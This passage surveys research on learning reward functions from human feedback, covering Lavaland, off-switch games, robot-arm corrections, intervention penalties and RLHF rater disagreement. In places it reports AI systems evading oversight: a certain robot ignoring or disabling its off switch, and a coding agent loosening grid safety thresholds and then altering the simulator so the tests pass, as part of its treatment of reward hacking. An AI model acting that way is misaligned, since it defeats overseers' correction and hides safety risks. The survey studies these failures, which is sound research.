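Uncertainty about lava alone does not keep the robot out of it. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot can take a 10-step route that crosses one lava cell or a 14-step route that avoids lava. The lava weight could be 0, −2 or −10, each equally likely. The average weight is −4, so both routes have an average value of −14. A robot that maximises the average would be indifferent between them, just as it would be if it were certain the weight was −4.

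Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case:

choose the route ξ that maximises the minimum, over the plausible weights w, of w · φ(ξ)

The shortcut's worst case is −10 − 10 = −20 and the long route's is −14, so the robot goes around. In practice, the program samples sets of weights from the probabilities it has inferred and plans against the worst of them. Choosing the worst weights for each cell separately worked better than choosing the one set that was worst for the whole route, because the sample then needed only one set for each kind of terrain that scored that terrain badly.

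Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same number of points to every route doesn't affect which one a robot picks if it compares averages, but it can affect a worst-case planner's choice if that number depends on the weights. In early trials, the best reference point was the average mix of features from the training map, which made the robot favor routes like the ones its designer had seen.

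The drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. In the paper's example, the test map contains a giant pot of gold. The training maps would be as uninformative about gold as about lava, so some of the plausible weights for gold would be negative and the robot would keep away. The method works without anyone noticing that lava is missing, but it doesn't teach the robot what lava is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this.

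### Questions for the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose such questions. In its example, Alice is programming a flight-booking assistant. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one in training, and it later books one.

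Inverse reward design can only infer that the $7 flight was the best on the training list. To learn about overnight flights, the program has to ask Alice to compare options she would never choose. It offers her two reward functions that ignore stops, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second. As with the dispatcher's detour, her choice implies a value: if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight one is worth more than $2 to her.

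The program chooses the question with the largest expected gain in information:

gain = (uncertainty about Alice's answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if her true objective were known)

The first term favours questions that Alice would answer differently under different plausible objectives. The second rules out questions that she would answer almost at random whatever her objective, such as a choice between two nearly identical flights.

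Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights with 20 features each and on a small navigation task. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did, and carefully chosen questions did better still. But the answers came from a program that used the same model of human error that the learning method assumed, and real designers may make different mistakes.

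*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) provides evidence from real people for a related method. Participants wrote a separate reward function for each training situation, and the program combined these as evidence about one underlying objective. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one function for all the situations together, and led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) in new situations. In the grid study, 30 people recruited online saw the correct route and adjusted the weights until the robot followed it. The grid study therefore tested how well people can translate a known goal into numbers, and could not show what happens when they forget a goal.

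Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training situations. The flight list contained overnight flights that Alice had overlooked, but Lavaland's training maps contained no lava, so no answer Alice could give about routes on those maps would determine lava's weight.

### One veto on a lava route

A person watching the robot work can supply this evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not include vetoes in Lavaland, so the numbers here only illustrate how one could extend their method.

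The robot proposes the 10-step route across one lava cell, and a supervisor vetoes it and sends the robot along the 14-step route. The shortcut saves 4 points and adds the lava weight, so its value U compared with the long route is 4, 2 or −6. Suppose the supervisor's mistakes follow Boltzmann rationality, like the dispatcher's, so that the chance of a veto is

P(veto) = 1 / (1 + e^U)

| Lava weight | Value of the shortcut (U) | Chance of a veto | Probability beforehand | Probability after a veto | Probability after permission |
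|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.526 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.333 | 0.105 | 0.472 |
| −10 | −6 | 0.998 | 0.333 | 0.879 | 0.001 |

The veto moves the average lava weight from −4 to about −9. A robot that maximises average reward rated the routes equally before the veto, and will now walk up to nine extra steps to avoid a lava cell.

The veto makes no difference to a robot that plans for the worst case, because it was already assuming a weight of −10. Permission would teach the robot more, because it almost rules out −10. Once that weight no longer appears in the robot's sample, the robot will cross lava whenever this saves more than two steps. Permission to approach a pot of gold would work the same way. If the log stored only vetoes, the robot would never become less cautious.

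As with the dispatcher, the result depends on the assumed error rate. If it takes two points of value, not one, to multiply the supervisor's odds by e, the same veto gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71. The result also depends on the list of candidates, since a veto prompted by a loose cable on the route would still count as evidence about lava. If the shortcut also crossed ice, one veto could not show which terrain prompted it, but the supervisor's response to a second proposal that crossed only the ice could.

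### Why a robot would wait for a veto

This example assumes that the robot announces its route and lets the supervisor stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that maximises a person's utility would have reason to do this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. Acting is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

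The lava numbers fit this game if the 14-step route replaces switching off. Acting at once is worth (4 + 2 − 6) / 3 = 0 on average. If the robot waits, a supervisor who never makes mistakes allows the shortcut in the two cases where it helps and blocks it in the third, so waiting is worth (4 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2. With the error-prone supervisor in the table, waiting is still worth 1.89.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about U that it can use before anything irreversible happens.

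The result reverses if the robot is certain and the person is fallible. A robot that is sure the lava weight is 0 values the shortcut at 4. The supervisor would veto it by mistake 1.8% of the time, so waiting is worth only 3.93, and the robot does better by ignoring the supervisor. To such a robot, a veto is just an error. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the advantage of waiting is

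Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² is its uncertainty about U, measured as variance. P(C) is the probability that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. E[π′] is the average increase in the chance of permission for each extra point of U, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value. Waiting is worthwhile when Δ is positive, so the person must be rational enough given how uncertain the robot is. The paper gives the example of a toddler, who isn't rational enough, riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason.

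Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the robot's reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people with bounded rationality and subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring to them. In the lava example, any penalty above 1.89 points would remove the robot's reason to wait.

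### Orders that no weights can explain

A robot that learns from people's decisions will eventually disagree with some of them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot and occasionally makes mistakes. The robot infers from the orders how much weight the person gives each feature of a situation. If it considers the right features, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to recognise orders that don't serve the person's aims.

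If the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, it obeys too little and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose it considers only steps and grass, and has three routes to choose from:

| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Lava cells (not a feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 3 | 1 |

The person orders route B to avoid the lava. B is exactly halfway between A and C in both steps and grass, so whatever the weights on those two features, its score is the average of theirs and can't be higher than both. A robot that picks the best route according to its estimated weights will therefore never obey this order, however often the person repeats it.

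Extra features are much less harmful than missing ones. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than robots that considered only the relevant ones, but still did better than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

They also found a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. The test uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. After a single order, a robot using this estimate will agree with the order if any weights could justify it. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period and makes a separate estimate from each one, as if it were the first. If it would often have chosen a different action based on these estimates, it is probably missing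 a feature, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test does not identify the missing feature, so someone still has to examine the orders that failed and work out that the missing feature is lava. It could also raise false alarms when there are many options and few features, because a person who makes a mistake will then often pick something that no weighting of those features could justify. But it uses overrides to detect a gap in the robot's hypothesis space without anyone having to guess in advance what is missing.

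### What happens to omitted attributes

A system's obedience protects people only while someone is giving it orders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective and nobody intervenes. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two because they are easier to measure. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100.

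Suppose the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, so the owner's total is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement by lowering the other two, the total first climbs to 20, when all four values are 5, and the system looks like a success. But its score is only 10 and can still rise, so it continues. It stops at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where its score and the owner's total are both 14.1, below the starting total.

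The loss in this example has a limit. Their theorem about unlimited loss, mentioned earlier, has two conditions:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings smaller and smaller benefits for the resources it uses, together with some technical assumptions.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

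Without the first condition, an incomplete objective can be harmless. If giving up one unit of diversity always added one unit of revenue, and the owner always valued a unit of revenue twice as much as a unit of diversity, the owner would gain from every trade.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the objective omits. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the system has to protect things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is for a person to update the objective repeatedly. This fails if the system will destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and the person's only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the included ones.

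Under that assumption, each update should include the attributes that would currently benefit the person most per unit of resources. The system then improves things for a while, and the person has to choose again before the priorities change. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the updates.

Combining the remedies can reach the best possible result. At each update, the objective includes only the attribute that most needs more resources and the one that least needs them, and the system leaves everything else alone. On the website, the person could first include revenue and well-being, which would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. The next objective would include engagement and diversity, which would move the same way and bring the total to 20.

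The proof assumes that the person always knows which attributes currently matter most, but a veto may come only after an omitted attribute has fallen too low. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee improvement for a supervisor who notices the decline in well-being a year late.

### When every attribute is present

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) responds to the philosopher Neth's complaint that this model is too narrow. According to the paper, Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out entirely. A proxy could also respond to every attribute, but in a simplified way. The paper gives conditions under which optimising this kind of proxy is also catastrophic.

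In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and testers check that the system's values match people's for all but a small share of them. If people consider no state perfect, a single mismatch can allow a catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. A system that agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause the crash. The theorem shows that such a system could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an objective is safe once it has a term for everything people have vetoed.

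In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable system. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

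An engineer who noticed this could add a penalty for it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a failure once they have found it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because a person who objects to one loosened threshold would presumably object to the next. They also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the information needed could still be enormous. They prove that a system with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the starting point even with a poor objective.

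Two other works from 2026 apply similar reasoning to current AI systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how developers train large models on proxy rewards built from human judgments, AI-generated labels or automatic checks. It calls the difference between such a reward and what the developers want the "proxy gap". *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* proves, under five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. It also derives an index meant to predict, before deployment, which aspects will suffer and how badly.

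All of these results concern objectives that stay fixed while the system optimises them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer could do better by updating the objective as the system works, using feedback on its behaviour and answers to its questions. They leave open when such updates would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

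## People who push a robot arm off its path

The supervisor in the lava example could only allow or veto a route, but someone working beside a robot arm can move it, which also shows the robot roughly what to do instead. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied an arm that carries a cup to a table while a person corrects it by pushing. They asked what the robot should learn from a push if it has no feature for what the person cares about.

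### How a push changes the weights

The arm plans its path by minimising a cost, which works like a reward function with the sign reversed:

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ is a feature of the whole path, such as the cup's height above the table added up over every point, and each θ is the weight on that feature. A larger weight on height makes the planner choose lower paths. When a person pushes the arm, the robot updates the weights as follows:

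1. It measures the force of the push at its joints.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path the person wants.
3. It calculates the features of the bent path and changes each weight by the rule

   new θ = old θ − α × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it.

The learning rate α controls how much one push can change the weights. Suppose the planned path has ten points, each 0.3 metres above the table, so the height feature, which is the sum of these heights, is 3.0. The weight on height is 0.2 and α is 0.5. Someone pushes the arm down, and the heights along the new path add up to 2.0. The new weight is 0.2 − 0.5 × (2.0 − 3.0) = 0.7, so the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the task, even after the person lets go. The size of the change depends partly on α, which the designer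 chooses, so the push is better evidence that the robot gave height too little weight than of what the weight should be.

### When the robot learns the wrong lesson

Now suppose the person wants the arm to stay farther from their body, and the robot has a feature for height but none for distance from people. The person pushes the arm away. A push on a jointed arm rarely changes only one thing, and the cup also drops a little, so the height feature falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The rule doubles the robot's penalty on height from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.5 × (2.6 − 3.0) = 0.4, although the person didn't care about height. The robot has learned nothing about keeping its distance, so it will carry the next cup lower and may come just as close.

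Bobu and colleagues use this case as their main illustration. In another example, a person keeps trying to hold a mug upright, but the robot has a feature only for height. The robot keeps changing how much weight it gives to height for no good reason, and the arm's path begins to oscillate.

Keeping a probability for each possible set of weights, as inverse reward design does, doesn't solve the problem. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, even when they all explain the push badly. The dispatcher calculation had the same weakness when its only possible explanations were a slip and a missing term.

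### Learning less from a push that no weights explain

The remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its features explain a push before learning from it. The method again assumes Boltzmann rationality, but the robot estimates β, the person's skill, from each push, whereas inverse reward design fixes it in advance. A low β suggests that the robot's features don't explain what the person is doing.

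The estimate relies on people not wanting to push harder than necessary. The robot looks for the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

- **‖u‖²** is the squared strength of the actual push, added up over the joints.
- **‖u\*‖²** is the squared strength of the gentlest push with the same effect on the features.
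- **k** is the number of joints, 7 for this arm.
- **λ** sets how much people are assumed to mind the effort.

Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down. If that push has a squared strength of 10 and the gentlest push that would lower the cup by the same amount has 9, the difference is 1, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5. Someone who wants the arm farther away pushes just as hard, but mostly sideways. A downward push with a squared strength of 1 would have lowered the cup by the same small amount, so the difference is 9 and the estimate is 7 / (2 × 9), or about 0.39.

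Recorded pushes then show how common each value of β̂ is when the robot has the relevant feature and when it lacks it. From these the robot calculates c, the probability that its features can explain the push, and uses it to scale the update:

new θ = old θ − α × c × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

If c is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and if c is 0, the weights don't change. With c = 0.1, the sideways push raises the weight on height only from 0.2 to 0.22.

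### Tests with a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing a seven-joint JACO arm to correct it as it carried a cup along a fixed path. Each person tried to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers then ran the algorithm on these pushes with different sets of features. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When that feature was missing, the push still usually changed the other features enough that the ordinary rule gave a wrong result.

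Another 12 people who had never used the robot then corrected it while it was learning. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the ordinary rule and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

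The study measured regret, defined here as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one. It also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since weights that move back and forth suggest that the robot is learning things and then unlearning them.

| Measure | Robot lacked the relevant feature | Robot had the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
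| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with the new rule (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the new rule (p = 0.0046). The new rule made no significant difference to their answers about whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

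The p-values make it unlikely that the reduction in unintended learning was due to chance, but they don't measure its size. The survey answers about understanding are unsurprising, because a robot that discounts a push does less damage but still doesn't do what the person asked. The desired path had also been shown to every participant beforehand, so the researchers knew what each push was for, which nobody would know in someone's home.

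### What low confidence leaves open

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* and described its limits. For example, a low β̂ can mean either that a feature is missing from the robot's hypothesis space or that the robot has the wrong model of how people behave. Someone who stumbles against the arm could produce the same low estimate as someone who wants it to keep its distance. The robot can tell that it shouldn't learn much from the push, but not whether the push was a mistake.

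In the paper's experiment with demonstrations, 12 people guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, single demonstrations were much less clear, even though the robot had a feature for that. The feature added up the cup's height at every point, so the best path dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the robot treated this as error. The right weights became clear only when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations.

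The robot can also be confident and wrong, because the features it has may explain a person's behaviour fairly well even when a relevant one is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. In the same experiment, the robot had no feature for distance from the person. When people were asked to keep the cup away from their bodies, its confidence was low, as intended. But from another starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from such a path that distance from the laptop mattered.

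This kind of mistake becomes more likely as a robot gains features, because some combination of weights will then fit almost any single push. This is a drawback of Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of too many features. A robot with many features needs more corrections, in more varied situations, before it can detect that something is still missing.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

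A robot that ignores a push it can't explain will repeat the behaviour that prompted the push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for "feature traces" when its confidence falls below a threshold. These are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person puts the end of the arm directly above the laptop and moves the arm away until the distance seems comfortable. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

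The robot uses the traces to train a small neural network, which takes the positions of the joints and nearby objects and produces a number φ between 0 and 1. Nobody has to supply the right number for each position. The network learns from the order of the points, since every earlier point in a trace should score higher than every later one. To allow for unsteady hands, the method treats each comparison as a matter of probability:

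P(point s ranks above point s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The traces in the experiments averaged 39 points. A trace of that length provides 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, so ten traces provide more than 7,000. The method also trains the network to score all the starting points near 1 and all the end points near 0.

The robot then adds the new feature to its cost function with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and applies the ordinary update. It learns what "close to the laptop" means from the traces, and the push is evidence of how much that closeness matters.

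An expert taught the network six features on the real arm. With ten traces per feature, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised hitting either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

Bobu and colleagues also compared traces with demonstrations of the whole task, from which another program learned the reward. The demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 points each, but the reward learned with traces was closer to the true one in all three tasks, however many traces or demonstrations the programs had. This is probably because a demonstration combines information about what matters with information about how to trade one thing against another, and the program has to separate them. A trace concerns only one feature, and it includes places that a good demonstration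 would avoid, such as the space just above the laptop.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features, giving ten traces for each. The pandemic prevented an in-person study, so they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were far better than an untrained network's, and their errors did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096). When an expert supplied the pushes needed to set the weights, the rewards built on these features were still better than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

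The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. So the study doesn't show that someone who pushes an arm away on instinct could work out what was bothering them and demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

The new feature is also limited to what the robot records. A network that receives only positions could learn to avoid the laptop, but not to take more care when the cup is full. Recording more doesn't fully solve this, because a network that received both positions and orientations sometimes learned accidental patterns from the small number of traces. The main experiments therefore used one or the other. An automatic method chose the right one about 85% of the time.

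*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the task so the robot can learn how to combine them.

### Keeping the old policy and learning the difference

A robot may already do most of its job well, in which case there is little reason to learn its whole objective again. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, describe a method that keeps the existing policy and learns only a residual reward, the difference between the objective the robot already has and the one its overseer acts on:

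overseer's reward = existing reward + θ × f

Here f stands for the features on which the two differ and θ for their weights. In one task, the existing reward makes a simulated car drive fast and avoid collisions, so it changes lanes freely. The overseer wants it to stay in the right-hand lane where possible. The method has five steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy while a person watches. The person takes control when they dislike what it is doing and hands it back when they are satisfied.
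2. If the person was in control for less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%, learning stops.
3. Otherwise, the program compares the features of the stretches the person controlled with those that the current policy produces in a simulator. It raises the weight on anything the person produced more of and lowers the weight on anything they produced less of.
4. It adjusts the policy to the new residual reward, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.
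5. It returns to step 1 with the new policy.

Suppose the lane feature is 1 in the right-hand lane, 0.5 in the middle and 0 on the left. The person takes over for ten steps and stays in the right-hand lane, for a total of 10. The current policy averages 5 over ten steps. With a step size of 0.05, the feature's weight rises from 0 to 0.05 × (10 − 5) = 0.25. As the policy moves to the right, the difference shrinks and the weight stops rising.

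The fourth step doesn't require knowing the existing reward. It uses residual Q-learning, which assumes that the old policy chose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. The logarithms of those probabilities give the program enough information about the old values that it only has to calculate how the residual reward changes them.

The method also learns from periods when the overseer does not intervene. It counts the early part of each period as behaviour that the overseer found good enough, much as the dispatcher's acceptances counted as evidence. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushed a wine bottle, this cut the average number of steps the overseer had to control from 3,338 to 2,342. It did not reduce that number in the driving task.

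Chen and colleagues then ran three trials of each method with human control. The table shows how many steps a person had to control before the intervention rate fell below 5%.

| Task | Residual reward only | Whole reward, starting from the old policy | Whole reward, starting from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated car in the right-hand lane | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Push a bottle near its base with a real arm | 423 | 564 | 879 |

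In the driving task, the residual method needed 49% fewer steps of human control than learning the whole reward from the same starting policy. In the bottle task it needed 25% fewer (423 versus 564), but that reduction is uncertain because there were so few trials, and the confidence intervals just overlap.

The researchers gave MEReQ the lane feature and a feature for the height of the arm's tip above the table, so the program only had to find their weights. It would not have found a feature that nobody had listed. Finding weights for listed features is the easier kind of repair, as with a delivery planner whose map already marks schools. One advantage of the method is that the correction stays separate from the old objective, like the allowance for youth in the Virginia example, so a designer can inspect or remove it.

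The simulated bottle task also shows why a low intervention rate is weak evidence that a robot has learned the right objective. The researchers had written the simulated overseer's reward, so they could score each learned policy on it. They compared policies from six methods, each after its intervention rate had fallen to 10% or less. The overseer's policy scored −116 on average. MEReQ came closest with −141, and the others ranged from −158 to −231.

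### Penalising every intervention

A simpler approach is to penalize the robot whenever someone intervenes and let it learn to avoid the penalty. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine when this works. They consider emergency stops, in which the overseer halts the robot without showing it what to do instead.

In one example, an overseer stops a simulated moon lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid this by landing gently or by never going near the ground. RLIF, a program that learned only to avoid interventions, kept the lander in the air.

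The "geometry" in the title describes how much such vetoes leave undecided. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the robot takes each action in each situation. All possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions form one of its faces. This face shrinks to a single point if the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, so avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. But if the overseer stops only one particular mistake, the face contains a huge range of policies, many of them useless.

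Something else must then select a policy from that face. Pronovost and colleagues use the policy the robot had before. Their method, RIFT, maximises the long-run total of

−(chance of an intervention) − ω × (difference from the old policy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between two policies by comparing the probabilities they give to each action. The number ω controls how strongly the robot keeps to its old policy.

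They prove that maximising this total is the same as adding a residual reward of −1 per intervention to the reward the old policy implicitly maximises. Penalising interventions is therefore a special case of the equation behind MEReQ, in which the only residual feature is whether the overseer intervenes. Nobody has to list features such as lanes or heights in advance. The drawback is that the robot learns which behaviour gets it stopped without learning what the overseer was protecting.

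RIFT never raises the expected rate of interventions, and it lowers that rate unless the old policy's was already as low as possible. This guarantee assumes that training finds the best solution, and it covers interventions, not success at the task. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that when at least two different patterns of behaviour cause equally few interventions, any rule for choosing among policies will pick the wrong one for some true reward. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the missing information has to come from an assumption, which here is that the old policy already pursues something useful.

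### Which interventions point the right way

Even with a useful old policy, a penalty helps only if the overseer intervenes in suitable places. Pronovost and colleagues derive a condition under which a small adjustment moves the robot towards the overseer's own way of doing the task. For every combination of situation and action, one calculates

(chance of an intervention) × (how often the robot does this − how often the overseer would)

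and adds up the results. The total must be positive, which means that the interventions mostly concern things the robot does more often than the overseer would.

Suppose a robot arm spends 30% of its time above a laptop, where the overseer would spend 5%, and 10% near the edge of the table, where the overseer would spend 20%. If the overseer stops the arm whenever it is above the laptop, and nowhere else, the total is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If a nervous overseer stops it only near the edge, the total is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The arm then learns from the penalty to avoid a place that the overseer would use more than the arm does. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame similarly distorted what judges' overrides revealed about their aims.

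The condition gives the direction of a small change and doesn't guarantee where full training will end. It also isn't strictly necessary for success at the task. In one experiment, the overseer stopped the moon lander even at descent speeds normal for an expert pilot program. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back for another attempt.

In most of the experiments, the simulated overseer knew the best policy and stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. The table gives success rates for the moon lander, including versions with an unreliable overseer.

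| Overseer | Avoiding interventions only (RLIF) | Also staying close to the old policy (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments when it should stop the lander | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. Needless stops are worse because they end the flight before the robot can learn from what would have come next.

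RIFT depends on how good the old policy is. Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded about half the time, and further training made no meaningful difference. In another test, the overseer reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement. Some of the landers trained with RIFT crashed, because the overseer had never objected to a crash and the old policy wasn't good enough to prevent every one.

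All of these overseers were programs that applied the same rule throughout. A person may stop a robot less often after a week because they have grown used to it or stopped watching closely, so the intervention rate could fall even if the robot had learned nothing.

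## Raters who disagree about chatbot answers

The robot-arm studies learned from one person at a time, or from people the researchers had given the same aim. Companies that train chatbots collect choices from hundreds or thousands of people, called raters, who may want different things. Each rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. A rater who rejects the answer a chatbot favours is much like the dispatcher, except that the next rater may prefer that answer.

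### One score from divided votes

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

P(a rater picks A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a pair of answers. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of raters pick A and 30% pick B, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.7. Dividing the probability of A by that of B leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7 / 0.3, so

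r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Suppose A is a brief answer about a medicine, and B is the longer version with a warning about alcohol. Perhaps all the raters want brevity, but each picks B by mistake three times in ten. Or perhaps 70% want brevity and the other 30% consistently care more about the warning. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way, because the calculation uses only the share of votes. Adding more raters would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

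### Asking the same raters again

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single anonymous votes cannot distinguish these explanations from each other, or from another in which some raters have no preference but the software forces them to choose. The table shows three crowds that all produce a 70/30 split.

| Crowd | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
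|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks it only 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

Two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 in every crowd. Asking the same people again shows which crowd is noisy and which is divided. Noisy raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while raters with fixed aims never contradict themselves.

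To state the general rule, Saravanan and colleagues count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Each rater has a long-run average between these values, and τ is the variance of those averages across raters. Then

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within raters) = τ / 2

In the divided crowd, τ is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and half of that is the 42-point difference in the table.

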